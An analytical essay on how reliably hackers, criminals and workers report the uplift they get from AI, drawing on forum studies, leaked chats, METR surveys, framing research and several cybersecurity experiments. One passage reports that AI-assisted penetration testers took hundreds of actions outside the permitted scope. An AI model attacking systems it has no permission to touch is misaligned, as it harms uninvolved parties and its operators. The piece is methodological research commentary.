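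Technical skill brings status on these forums, which can bias posts in either direction. Members may exaggerate what they have built with AI, or they may dismiss it as a crutch for people who can't program. One malware programmer in Dupont and colleagues' sample argued that AI wasn't good enough for the job, then wondered whether they were only saying so to protect their own work. Some posts are written by undercover security analysts, who have to post regularly to keep their cover, or by chatbots, which some members use to build up their reputation.

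Concealment makes the estimate too low, since anyone with a valuable method has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues recognise this problem but argue that real gains would have left traces, such as guides, tools for sale and members showing off. This argument is fair for methods that people can sell, but weaker for methods that lose their value once others know them, such as exploiting an unknown flaw in a popular product.

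In the same study, discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined. The researchers suggest that members talked about it less because the methods had started to work. If so, a lack of discussion about other uses of AI doesn't reliably show that they have failed.

### Leaked chats, prompt histories and interviews

Private messages avoid some of these problems because the writers aren't advertising to strangers. In internal chats leaked in May 2026, the administrator of a group called The Gentlemen told colleagues that he had built its control panel in three days with AI, but that one still has to understand the code and correct it. Members also discussed having a model sort through stolen data, but one admitted to having no idea how to do it. Evidence of what criminals can do can go out of date within weeks. By late June, an attacker possibly linked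 to the group was using Claude to pick out valuable systems during break-ins, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*.

The three days are a rare example of a criminal saying how long work with AI took, but the administrator didn't estimate how long the panel would have taken without it. Check Point Research also had only about 44 megabytes of a leak that the seller put at 16 gigabytes, with nine active accounts, and the seller chose which parts to release. Vectra AI's *From Conti to The Gentlemen* describes similar everyday uses in leaked chats from another ransomware group, Black Basta, including debugging, composing a deceptive message and collecting victims' contact details.

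Prompt histories are better evidence than forum posts or chats because they record what people did with AI rather than what they claimed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that coding tools leave these files on the machines that run them. The histories that Axios describes come from this research. Like the forum studies, they show that novices struggled to get beyond building the tools for an attack. But they also show that sophisticated hackers benefited from using AI to automate the search for unknown flaws. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account of this use. Cisco's evidence may just be more recent, but it fits the suspicion that the most capable users keep quiet. The histories also have a selection effect, because careful criminals don't leave their files exposed.

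For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, that run romance scams. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them victims of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles. The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. They used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies.

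The 34 scam workers weren't a random sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and some may have come from the same compounds. If the sample had been random, the finding that all 34 used AI would suggest that at most about 9% of scam workers didn't. Many had escaped or left, so this study reached the kind of people hacker surveys miss. Survivors of forced labour also have little reason to boast about AI. The result doesn't contradict the scepticism on hacking forums, since the scam workers spent their days writing messages, which chatbots do well. It is evidence about how common AI is in this kind of fraud, but not about how much more money the scams make with it, and it can't be applied to hacking.

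### What offenders can report reliably

Criminologists have been asking offenders about their own crimes since the middle of the twentieth century, in schools, in prisons and on the street, and have checked many of the answers against official records. Many people will admit to an offence if they trust the researcher to keep it secret. Offenders are more reliable about whether they have done something than about how often. A few very active offenders commit a large share of all crimes, so a handful of exaggerated answers can change the average. Researchers get better answers when they ask about particular events or go through a calendar of the past year with the offender.

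Such interviews could probably establish whether criminals use AI, for which steps, and what happened the last time they tried. Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing forum members as a next step. Estimates of how much faster or more successful AI has made someone deserve much less trust, because that person has to guess how they would have done without it.

Criminologists can also make it less risky to answer. In one version of a technique called randomised response, each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands on heads, and answers truthfully if it lands on tails, so a yes doesn't incriminate anyone. Suppose 100 criminals are asked "Did you use AI in your last attack?" and 70 say yes. About 50 will have said yes because of the coin, so about 20 of the other 50 answered yes truthfully, which puts the share who used AI at around 40%. This technique doesn't stop anyone from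 boasting, and the researchers still have to find criminals who will take part.

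## How wording, sponsors and expectations change the answers

Honest respondents can give very different figures depending on the question. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked the same people how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. The respondents were mostly academics, engineers and researchers rather than hackers, but METR asked them to compare their work with what it would have been without AI, which the big hacker surveys don't do.

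### Why speed exceeds value

The main reason for the gap is probably that people take on extra tasks because AI has made them quick, like the hacker who checks 50 websites a week instead of 5. One such task can account for most of the answer. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI makes no difference to the rest of the week. That person can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30).

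In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the time AI would save on the work a person did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is the time it saves on the work they do now. Uplift in value is how much more worthwhile work they produce once they can choose their tasks freely. Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

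The first measure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI does well, while the last is too high because it includes work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

METR illustrates this with an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for code changes, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is somewhere in between. In a second example, AI makes code changes five times as fast, and the gain is 67% for the old day's work, 200% for the new day's work and 124% in value. The better AI gets, the more a question about speed can overstate value, and part of any rise in reported speed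 from year to year may come from this growing gap.

The order can be reversed if people misjudge where AI helps and spend their time on the wrong tasks. There is other evidence that task choice matters. Some developers in METR's late-2025 experiment said they attempted different kinds of tasks now that they had AI agents (METR 2026). METR (2026) also estimated time savings from seven staff members' transcripts of work with a coding agent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the analyst believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower. Better recall wouldn't remove that difference, because the estimates didn't depend on anyone's memory.

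### How METR checked the answers

METR couldn't observe what respondents would have done without AI, so it checked each respondent's answers against each other. It removed 10 of the 359 respondents for patterns of contradictory or careless answers, such as shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Only about a third of the respondents had no suspicious answers. Most of the main results stayed the same with a stricter or looser filter, although the median for speed could change.

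METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. That suggests they do believe AI is valuable to them, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because it had to use an AI model to estimate the salaries. Consistent answers also can't show that a belief is correct, since someone who wrongly thinks AI has doubled their output can give answers that match that belief throughout the survey.

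A selection effect is also likely, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while METR's staff and their contacts were much more willing to.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible explanations. The staff know about its early-2025 trial, in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them, and may have adjusted their answers to avoid the same mistake. They may also have adjusted too far. The other two possibilities are that they do different work from other respondents, or that they are less free to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first. If either of the first two is right, knowing about a study changed how people described their own work.

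METR then looked closely at the seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. Two had public results, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims about AI agents that METR found suspicious. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two. So it didn't confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven. Bug bounty platforms could check extreme answers more easily, because they have records of every hacker's accepted reports and payments.

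### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented. Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in their 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, and most of them chose the gamble. Wording also affects what people say about their own behaviour, according to *Self-reports*, a review of research on survey questions.

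METR asked survey respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers. Wording can therefore change the estimated gain even when both questions are about value.

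A question can also presuppose that AI helps. A hacker who lost an afternoon to a false lead from AI would find it hard to answer "How many hours does AI save you?" HackerOne asked its customers this kind of question about its own AI. A more neutral survey would first ask whether AI made the last job faster, slower or neither, and then by how much.

Surveys can also ask what would happen if people lost access to AI. In Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025), technology workers expected only modest falls in productivity if they could no longer use language models. Half of the users in that survey spent two hours a week or less with these models, and METR surveyed different people a year later, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The same effect is also a smaller percentage when described as a loss. If AI doubles a hacker's output, losing it cuts output by 50%,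 and a gain of 25% becomes a loss of 20%.

### What the sponsor hopes to hear

Demand characteristics are cues that reveal to participants what the researcher or sponsor hopes to find. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described how far people will go to be useful. Acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically replied "Why?", while those asked to do them as part of an experiment replied "Where?" Some participants spent hours adding up numbers and tearing each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and later explained the task as a test of endurance.

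Orne argued that participants try to work out what a study is meant to show and then, mostly without realising it, behave in ways that support it. Their cues include rumours, the invitation and the procedure itself. He also suspected that very obvious cues can have the opposite effect, because people who notice what the researcher wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest.

Hackers who answer Bugcrowd's survey know that the company sells security testing and benefits from the idea that hackers with AI are worth paying for. Bugcrowd's chief executive writes in his introduction to the 2026 edition that AI is expanding hackers' "impact exponentially". The respondents hadn't read that when they answered, but they could probably guess his view. In the same survey, 85% said that Bugcrowd's platform offers more opportunities than others. It was easy to see that Bugcrowd would like that answer,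 but this doesn't prove that they were flattering the sponsor, because many of them may have joined for those opportunities.

The problem could be worse inside an AI company. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for its staff, is the respondent's name. Employees then report how much of their work involves Claude, the product their employer sells.

Experiments suggest that the wish to please researchers usually has only a small effect on answers. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson told some of their more than 12,000 participants what the researchers hoped to find, and this didn't change the results. Even paying people to give the expected answers didn't consistently work. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that the impact is probably limited. Political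 scientists found no evidence that naming a university rather than a marketing firm as the sponsor of an online survey affected the quality of the answers.

This is less reassuring for surveys of hackers. Mummolo and Peterson studied differences between randomly assigned groups. If exaggeration raises both groups' figures by 10 points, the difference between them stays the same, but a single figure such as "74% believe AI increases the value of hacking" would be 10 points too high. Hackers may also have different motives. Corneille and Lush (2023) distinguish between knowing what a researcher expects and wanting to go along with it. A stranger in an online study has little reason to care about the result, but a hacker who earns money through a platform may want to impress its customers.

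### Believing that AI helped

Expectations can also change what people sincerely believe. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles. In some rounds, the researchers told them that an AI system was adapting the task to help them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard throughout. People expected to do better with the imaginary help, and after finishing they still believed they had. In a follow-up, *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system even when the researchers had told them it would make them worse.

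Real AI tools do much more than a placebo, but hackers who expect them to help may still credit them for work they would have done just as well alone. Promising anonymity wouldn't correct this, because the hackers would already be answering honestly.

Nobody seems to have run the placebo experiment on hackers. The closest test of their expectations is the Tularosa Study, in which more than 130 professional red teamers attacked copies of a simulated network. Researchers warned some of them that the network might contain deception. Of the participants included in the analysis, 28 got this warning when there were no decoys. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) found in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* that decoys and a warning together changed the attackers' behaviour the most.

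A related analysis, *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), reports that red teamers who believed they were being deceived were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt. The belief may have caused the doubt, or hackers who were already struggling may have decided that someone was tricking them. Experiments in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) exploited attackers' aversion to losses to lure them into fast but risky options that wasted their time. Hackers are evidently as easy to influence in this way as other people, but the experiments tested how they attack, not how they answer surveys.

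### Pride, fear and secrecy

In Bugcrowd's latest survey, 98% of hackers said they were proud of their work and 95% called hacking an art form. People who feel that way may be reluctant to give a chatbot credit, which would lower their estimates of how much AI helps them. But hackers may also be afraid of seeming outdated, and those who rarely use AI might not want to admit it. In the same survey, 51% named AI as one of the most valuable skills to have, and one hacker wrote in the report that without technology like AI "we risk falling behind".

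In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 ordinary users said they had hidden their use of AI from somebody at least once. The share among all users may be lower, because the survey was about secret use and may have attracted people who had hidden theirs. Criminals have stronger reasons to hide their use and, as their forum posts suggest, to exaggerate it.

| Influence | Likely effect on reported uplift | Tested on hackers? |
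|---|---|---|
| Question presupposes a benefit | Higher | No, inferred from research on framing |
| Sponsor sells AI security | Higher, or lower if the cue is too obvious | No, inferred from Orne; effects in other surveys are small |
| Belief that AI helps | Higher | Not for AI; the Tularosa Study tested warnings of deception |
| Professional pride | Lower | No, inferred from hackers' stated attitudes |
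| Fear of seeming outdated | Higher | No, inferred from hackers' stated attitudes |
| Criminals' boasting or secrecy | Either | Not in surveys; forum posts suggest both |

*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) describes research on attackers' biases as a young field and notes that earlier work focused on attackers' skills. The directions in the table are therefore guesses, and nobody knows whether the influences that raise the answers outweigh those that lower them.

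### One question in three versions

Bugcrowd reports the share of hackers who believe AI technologies increase the value of hacking. To measure uplift, it could instead ask one of three questions that correspond to METR's three measures.

A hypothetical hacker works 40 hours a week. Before AI, she spent 36 hours testing one large website by hand and 4 hours scanning four small ones, and earned $2,000. AI doesn't help with the manual testing, but it cuts a scan from an hour to six minutes. She now spends 30 hours on manual testing and 10 hours scanning 100 small sites, and earns $2,400.

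| Question | What it measures | Her accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long would a typical week's work from before you had AI take you now? | Uplift on old tasks | 36.4 hours instead of 40, or 1.1 times as fast |
| How long would last week's work have taken you without AI? | Uplift on new tasks | 130 hours instead of 40, or 3.25 times as fast |
| How much would you have earned last week without AI? | Uplift in value, counted in earnings | $2,000 instead of $2,400, or 1.2 times as much |

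A company that wanted to advertise AI would choose the second question, and it wouldn't have to make anything up. With the original question, the survey would record only that she said yes.

The third version is closest to what matters for risk, but bounties depend on luck and on how much companies are paying, and a single week is too short to average this out. Earnings also don't measure harm. This version is the hardest to answer, too, because the hacker has to imagine choosing different targets as well as working at a different speed. METR likewise found that respondents had a harder time thinking about value than about speed.

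### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to randomise the wording. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that when respondents are randomly assigned to different versions, any difference in their answers comes from the wording or from chance. Bugcrowd had more than 2,000 responses, enough to give each of two versions to about 1,000 hackers. If about 74% agreed with one version, a difference of more than about 4 points would be hard to explain by chance. This would show how much the wording matters, but not which version is closer to the truth.

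The same approach works for hackers' wish to please the researcher. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, suggest creating this pressure on purpose. A platform could tell one random group of hackers that it expects AI to help a lot and another that it expects AI to help little. If the groups reported average gains of 60% and 40%, the average without any pressure would probably be between the two. This assumes that the deliberate hints are at least as strong as the ones hackers normally pick up. Orne proposed a simpler check, which is to show the materials to people who won't take part and ask them what they think the researcher wants to prove.

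Questions are less vague when they specify a task or date. For *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a staff member at a software company interviewed colleagues from eleven teams and asked about a recent task. One task is easier to remember than an average over a year, but people may choose their most impressive one, so it is better to ask about the latest. Both sides' expectations may also have influenced the recorded answers, because the interviewer was a colleague, made no recordings and sometimes condensed what people said.

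Tying a question to a date has similar limits. Anthropic asks its staff what percentage of their work involved AI twelve months ago, in bands 20 points wide, so a rise from 41% to 59% would not show up. Respondents also have to remember their habits from a year earlier. A survey of hackers could instead describe a standard practice target and ask how long an attack on it would take with and without AI. Everyone would then be estimating the same job, but that job might be unlike their real work.

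List experiments are designed to measure conduct that people don't want to admit. One random group sees a few harmless statements, another sees the same statements plus the sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.5, about 30% of people have done the sensitive thing, but nobody can tell who. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) used this method partly because people trust it more than randomised response, the coin-toss technique. The method works only if respondents count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others.

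In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who take online studies for money about whether they had ever used AI to help complete one. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes. A list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other participants, all weekly users, and found that 68.4% had used it to help complete a study.

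Differences between the groups probably don't explain the whole gap. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of those had used it on a study and nobody else had, the overall share would be about 43%, three times the result of the list experiment. The 408 had completed about 1,750 studies each on average, which gave them many chances to use AI at least once. AI help appeared in only 1% of their submissions, so some people may have forgotten using it, a problem that a list experiment can't fix even if it makes people less afraid to answer.

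The list experiment is also imprecise. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, it had a margin of error of about 4.5 points with nearly 2,000 people, while the direct question had a margin of about 2.8 points with only about 500. Researchers who could survey only a few hundred criminals would learn very little from a list experiment.

A survey can include an invented tool to catch people who overclaim. If 8% of hackers say they use an AI scanner that doesn't exist, some of the claims about real tools are probably false too. But criminal AI products come and go under similar names, so an honest respondent could confuse the invented tool with a real one. This also wouldn't catch a hacker who uses real tools but exaggerates how much they help.

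METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the people at their company, since these observers might give more grounded answers about value. The head of a penetration testing team can compare many testers and see which results clients pay for. But a manager who chose the AI tools has a reason to defend the purchase, and freelance bug bounty hunters have no manager. The best substitute may be the platform staff who check their reports, although these staff see only what hackers submit, not how long the work took.

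### Why METR still recommends surveys

METR argues that surveys are worth running despite these flaws because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work and can provide information on things that other methods can't easily measure. Benchmarks may cover only tasks that are easy to score. Trials could become even more expensive as tasks get harder, because participants without AI would take increasingly longer than those with it. Data from AI products cover a huge number of users, but those users chose when to use AI.

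Repeating a survey with the same people would make it more useful. METR's respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR wants to survey them again and compare their forecasts with their later answers. If respondents exaggerate consistently, the exaggeration would partly cancel out when comparing years, but it would still distort the estimate for any one year.

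## Hackers' opinions compared with their measured performance

To find out whether people are right about how much AI helps them, researchers have to ask about the gain and also measure it. The difference between the two results is the perception gap:

perception gap = gain that people report − gain that researchers measure

A positive gap means that people overestimate AI's help, and a negative one means that they underestimate it.

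The best-known example comes from software development. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, so they overestimated AI's help by 39 percentage points. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and even at the low end they overestimated AI's help by 22 points.

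That result is out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks later tools probably do speed developers up. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR believes the estimates understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

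The performance measurements also have problems. The developers in the second experiment recorded their own working times, which some found hard because they did other work while an AI agent was running.

### Liking the help and doing better with it

Security researchers have found similar mismatches in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to analyse malicious software. A tool called a decompiler turns the program back into something like source code, but it can't recover the names the programmers gave their variables, so the reader sees labels such as "a1" and "a2" instead.

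Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, tested whether AI-generated names make decompiled code easier to understand. They used DIRTY, a specialised model that predicts the names and data types of variables and is much narrower than a chatbot. The 40 participants were 30 students, 9 professionals and one unemployed person, all with some experience of reverse engineering. They read four short pieces of code and answered two questions about each. For each piece, participants saw either the decompiler's ordinary output or a version with DIRTY's names and types, chosen at random.

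Participants clearly preferred DIRTY's names, but the names didn't measurably improve their accuracy or speed. With DIRTY, the odds of a correct answer were about 7% lower and each answer took about 26 seconds longer, but chance could explain both differences. The study was also too small to rule out a useful gain. Given the standard error, its results are compatible with anything from 40% lower odds of a correct answer to 45% higher odds.

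In one question, participants had to match the three inputs of a function, a self-contained section of a program, to their purposes. DIRTY had suggested sensible names but attached two of them to the wrong inputs. Almost everyone who saw the ordinary code answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong. Most of them had trusted the names, while those who got it right had checked how the code used each input. Across the whole study, participants who answered incorrectly tended to rate DIRTY's suggested types more highly.

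On another piece of code, participants who saw DIRTY's version were more often right and faster on average, yet many said its data types had hindered them. Nobody who saw the ordinary version made that complaint, although they did worse. So in a single study of about an hour, people trusted the tool too much on one piece of code and too little on another. Yang and colleagues conclude that users' preferences alone aren't a reliable measure of such a tool's usefulness. Participants may have had a good reason for their preference, since meaningful names could make the work less tiring without making the answers better.

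General language models can do much more than rename variables, and some reverse engineers benefit from them. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) surveyed 153 reverse engineers and then tested 48 of them, half of whom called themselves novices and half experts. In the survey, 68% said that language models were sometimes useful for reverse engineering, 24% simply said yes, and the rest said no.

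Each participant studied two programs that the researchers had designed to be equally difficult, one of them, chosen at random, with AI help. The help was inside the decompiler, where participants could ask models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to summarise code, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions. Participants couldn't run the programs or use other tools. At the end, they explained in writing how to obtain the secret flag. Two graders scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the researchers divided the score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate".

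AI raised the novices' rate by about 98%, while the experts' rate showed no statistically significant change. With AI, the two groups' rates no longer differed significantly, but a study with 24 people in each group could easily miss a real difference.

There is some reason to doubt the near-doubling. Basque and colleagues report that the novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it. But in an earlier check on whether the self-described experts were better, they put the novices' unaided rate at 0.06, and they don't explain the difference. An increase from 0.06 to 0.07 would be only about 17%. Points per minute is also an awkward measure of hacking success. Someone who scores 3 points in 30 minutes and gives up has a higher rate than someone who earns all 8 points in two hours, but only the second person knows how to get the flag.

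Participants had just worked both with and without AI, so they were in a better position than most survey respondents to compare the two. On the questionnaire, 44 of the 48 agreed that AI support had let them understand the program's functions faster, according to the table of answers in Basque and colleagues. Even if the other four were all experts, 20 of the 24 experts agreed, although the experts as a group had no significant gain. The exact count may be unreliable, because the table contradicts the paper's text on two other statements. For example, the number of participants who found the programs representative of real software is 39 in the text but 31 in the table.

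The experts who agreed that AI had sped up their understanding of functions may have been right about some functions. With AI, experts spent much less time on four functions that contained well-known algorithms, but much more time on two that were unique to the test programs. An expert who remembered the four quick functions could truthfully agree, even if the whole job had gone no better.

Opinions about particular features were more informative. Participants thought that code summaries were helpful and that the vulnerability search was harmful, which matched the measurements. People who used the vulnerability search more had lower scores, and three participants reported a flaw that the AI had made up. The search may not have caused all the low scores, because people who were already lost may have been more likely to try it. For most other features, Basque and colleagues found that opinions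 matched the results less well, and that experts tended to overestimate how useful some features were.

### Disappointment with a capable model

People can also underrate AI because they have used it badly. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) studied 41 contestants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest. The 17 challenges were new, so neither people nor models could have seen the solutions before. Contestants could use three Claude models through a chat assistant, and they answered questionnaires before and after the contest.

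Their trust in AI fell, as did their estimate of how many challenges it could help them solve. They complained of flawed reasoning, invented facts and code that didn't work. Only 44% still planned to use AI for security work.

The researchers gave the same challenges to 12 autonomous agents, which combined each of the three Claude models with four different agent designs. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in computing. Another agent running the same model, Sonnet 4.5, scored only 900 points, so the score depended heavily on the software around the model. The comparison also favoured the agents in some ways, because each had up to three attempts at every challenge, and for one of the four designs the researchers reported results from only the best of six sets of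 instructions.

The contestants therefore underestimated what the models could do, but they may have been right about how much the models had helped them. Tang and colleagues analysed 168 chat logs and concluded that the main bottleneck was often the contestants' prompting, including their failure to give the AI enough context. Contestants with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they worked on with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. Those with little experience also received most of the refusals that contestants found frustrating, including one who had simply asked for a target's social security number.

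Prompting probably isn't the whole explanation. The agents could run commands themselves, whereas contestants had to copy the assistant's commands to their own machines and paste the results back. Contestants who knew more about AI may also have been better hackers in general. A fairer test would train randomly chosen contestants in prompting and see whether their scores improved.

The logs also show that contestants used AI differently from how they had said they would. Before the contest, 80% expected to work by trial and error with it, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the assistant to solve it. Most had also said that they preferred to understand a command before running it, but they rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's commands and typically came back with the output within 23 seconds. Predictions made before a stressful contest aren't quite the same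 as a hacker's account of last month's work. Still, the mismatch is a reason for caution about surveys that ask how people use AI, even though this is what surveys should be best at measuring.

In their final questionnaire, Tang and colleagues asked contestants how much time they thought AI had saved them. They couldn't measure how far these estimates were from the actual saving because there was no comparison group without AI.

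### A large gain and a missing question

The most relevant measurements come from an experiment on penetration testing, which is much closer to a real attack than reading code or solving puzzles. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, combines a survey of 167 people who have done penetration testing with a test of 40. About 96% of the survey responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, and the median respondent had three years' experience.

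In the survey, 95% of respondents had used language models for penetration testing in the past year. More than half of these users mainly worked with general coding agents such as Claude Code, and only 9% mainly used a chatbot. They also said how often they used AI for each stage of an attack, how much of that stage it could do alone and what went wrong. Even if AI became able to do the whole job, 85% of respondents would want to keep a human involved.

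The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Those members were given Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Every participant had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same company-like network. They started from one address on its outer edge and could reach the internal systems only by breaking into something else first. Experts checked each security flaw that participants reported and scored its severity from 1 to 8 points.

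| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 2.5 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | 4.3 |
| Mean number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Share who reached internal systems | 65% | 15% | 4.3 |
| Share who acted outside the permitted scope | 75% | 10% | 7.5 |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, so a few very high scorers can't explain the result. The highest score, 158, belonged to someone working without AI. The size of the gain is less certain. The share of people who reached internal systems differed by 50 percentage points, but with 20 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70. The experiment also covered only one network and one AI model.

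Yu and colleagues report no survey questions about how much more people found with AI, how much faster they worked or how much further they got into a network. They also report no estimates from the 40 participants of how much AI had helped them. It's therefore impossible to tell whether penetration testers overestimate or underestimate a gain of the size measured in the experiment.

The participants' reports provide a small clue about how well they could have judged AI's help. The researchers extracted 411 claimed findings from the reports of the group with AI and 139 from those of the other group. They rejected about a quarter of the claims from the group with AI and about a fifth of the others. The group with AI therefore had 3.0 times as many claimed findings as the other group, but 2.7 times as many confirmed ones. Participants who judged AI's help by the number of findings they reported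 would have overestimated it slightly, a much smaller error than in METR's early-2025 trial, where participants misjudged even the direction of AI's effect.

The survey's answers about AI's weaknesses fit the experiment's results fairly well. Only 38% of respondents thought that AI could extend an attack after the first break-in by itself or with limited checking. When the researchers let the same AI attack the network alone, in a single run, it scored 76 points, more than the average person with AI, but never reached an internal system. Of the 20 people with AI, 13 did. In one case, the AI concluded that it had run out of options, but broke through after its user told it to keep looking.

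Respondents also worried that AI would attack systems it had no permission to touch. Among those who usually give AI a goal and let it work out the steps, 43% named this as one of their two main problems. In the experiment, 15 of the 20 people with AI went outside the permitted scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without. The group with AI took 505 out-of-scope actions, although four people took 87% of them.

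A penetration tester whose AI tool attacks the wrong company's server may lose a client or face legal trouble, so testers can reasonably count this risk against AI when asked how valuable it is. Criminals aren't limited to permitted targets, so they can ignore this drawback. If they gain as much from AI as the testers did, legal hackers' opinions of AI would understate its value to criminals.

### Whether the gap has a stable sign or size

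Only METR's early-2025 trial produced both a reported and a measured gain in the same unit, and its participants weren't hackers.

| Study | What people thought | What researchers measured | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | AI made them about 20% faster | Tasks took 19% longer | 39 points too optimistic |
| Yang and colleagues | Preferred AI's names for variables | No significant gain in accuracy or speed | No size; too trusting on one task, too critical on another |
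| Tang and colleagues | Lost trust in AI | No group without AI | Unknown; too pessimistic about the models themselves |
| Basque and colleagues | 44 of 48 said they understood functions faster | Large gain for novices, no significant gain for experts | No size; experts probably too optimistic about the whole job |
| Yu and colleagues | No estimate of the gain | Mean score 2.5 times as high | Unknown |

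People can overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps them. Participants in METR's trial overestimated it, but Yang's participants underrated a tool that seems to have helped them on one task, and Tang's contestants gave up on models that could have beaten most of them. There is too little evidence to say how far hackers' opinions typically are from their measured performance.

The gap also depends on which outcome we compare people's answers with. In Yu and colleagues' study, the mean score rose 2.5 times with AI, and the share of people who reached internal systems rose 4.3 times. A penetration tester who estimated that AI made people three times as effective would have overestimated the first increase and underestimated the second.

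### Why a correction can't simply be reused

If people's errors followed a fixed pattern, researchers could measure the pattern once and use it to correct every later survey. The simplest pattern is a straight line:

reported gain = a + b × true gain + error

Here a is the average gain people would report if AI made no difference to them. The slope, b, is how much the reported gain rises for each extra point of true gain. The error covers everything else that affects an individual's answer, such as a bad memory or a good mood. If b is 1 and a is the same for everyone, one only has to subtract a to correct the reports.

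METR's trial can't establish that, since one pair of averages fits many different lines relating reported gains to true gains. Measured as the percentage of time saved, the developers' true gain was −19% and their reported gain was +20%. Each line in the following table fits those figures exactly. The last column uses the line to correct a new survey in which hackers report saving 40% of their time.

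| Constant a | Slope b | Prediction for METR's developers | True saving behind a report of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 39 − 19 = 20 | 1% |
| 29.5 | 0.5 | 29.5 − 9.5 = 20 | 21% |
| 24.75 | 0.25 | 24.75 − 4.75 = 20 | 61% |

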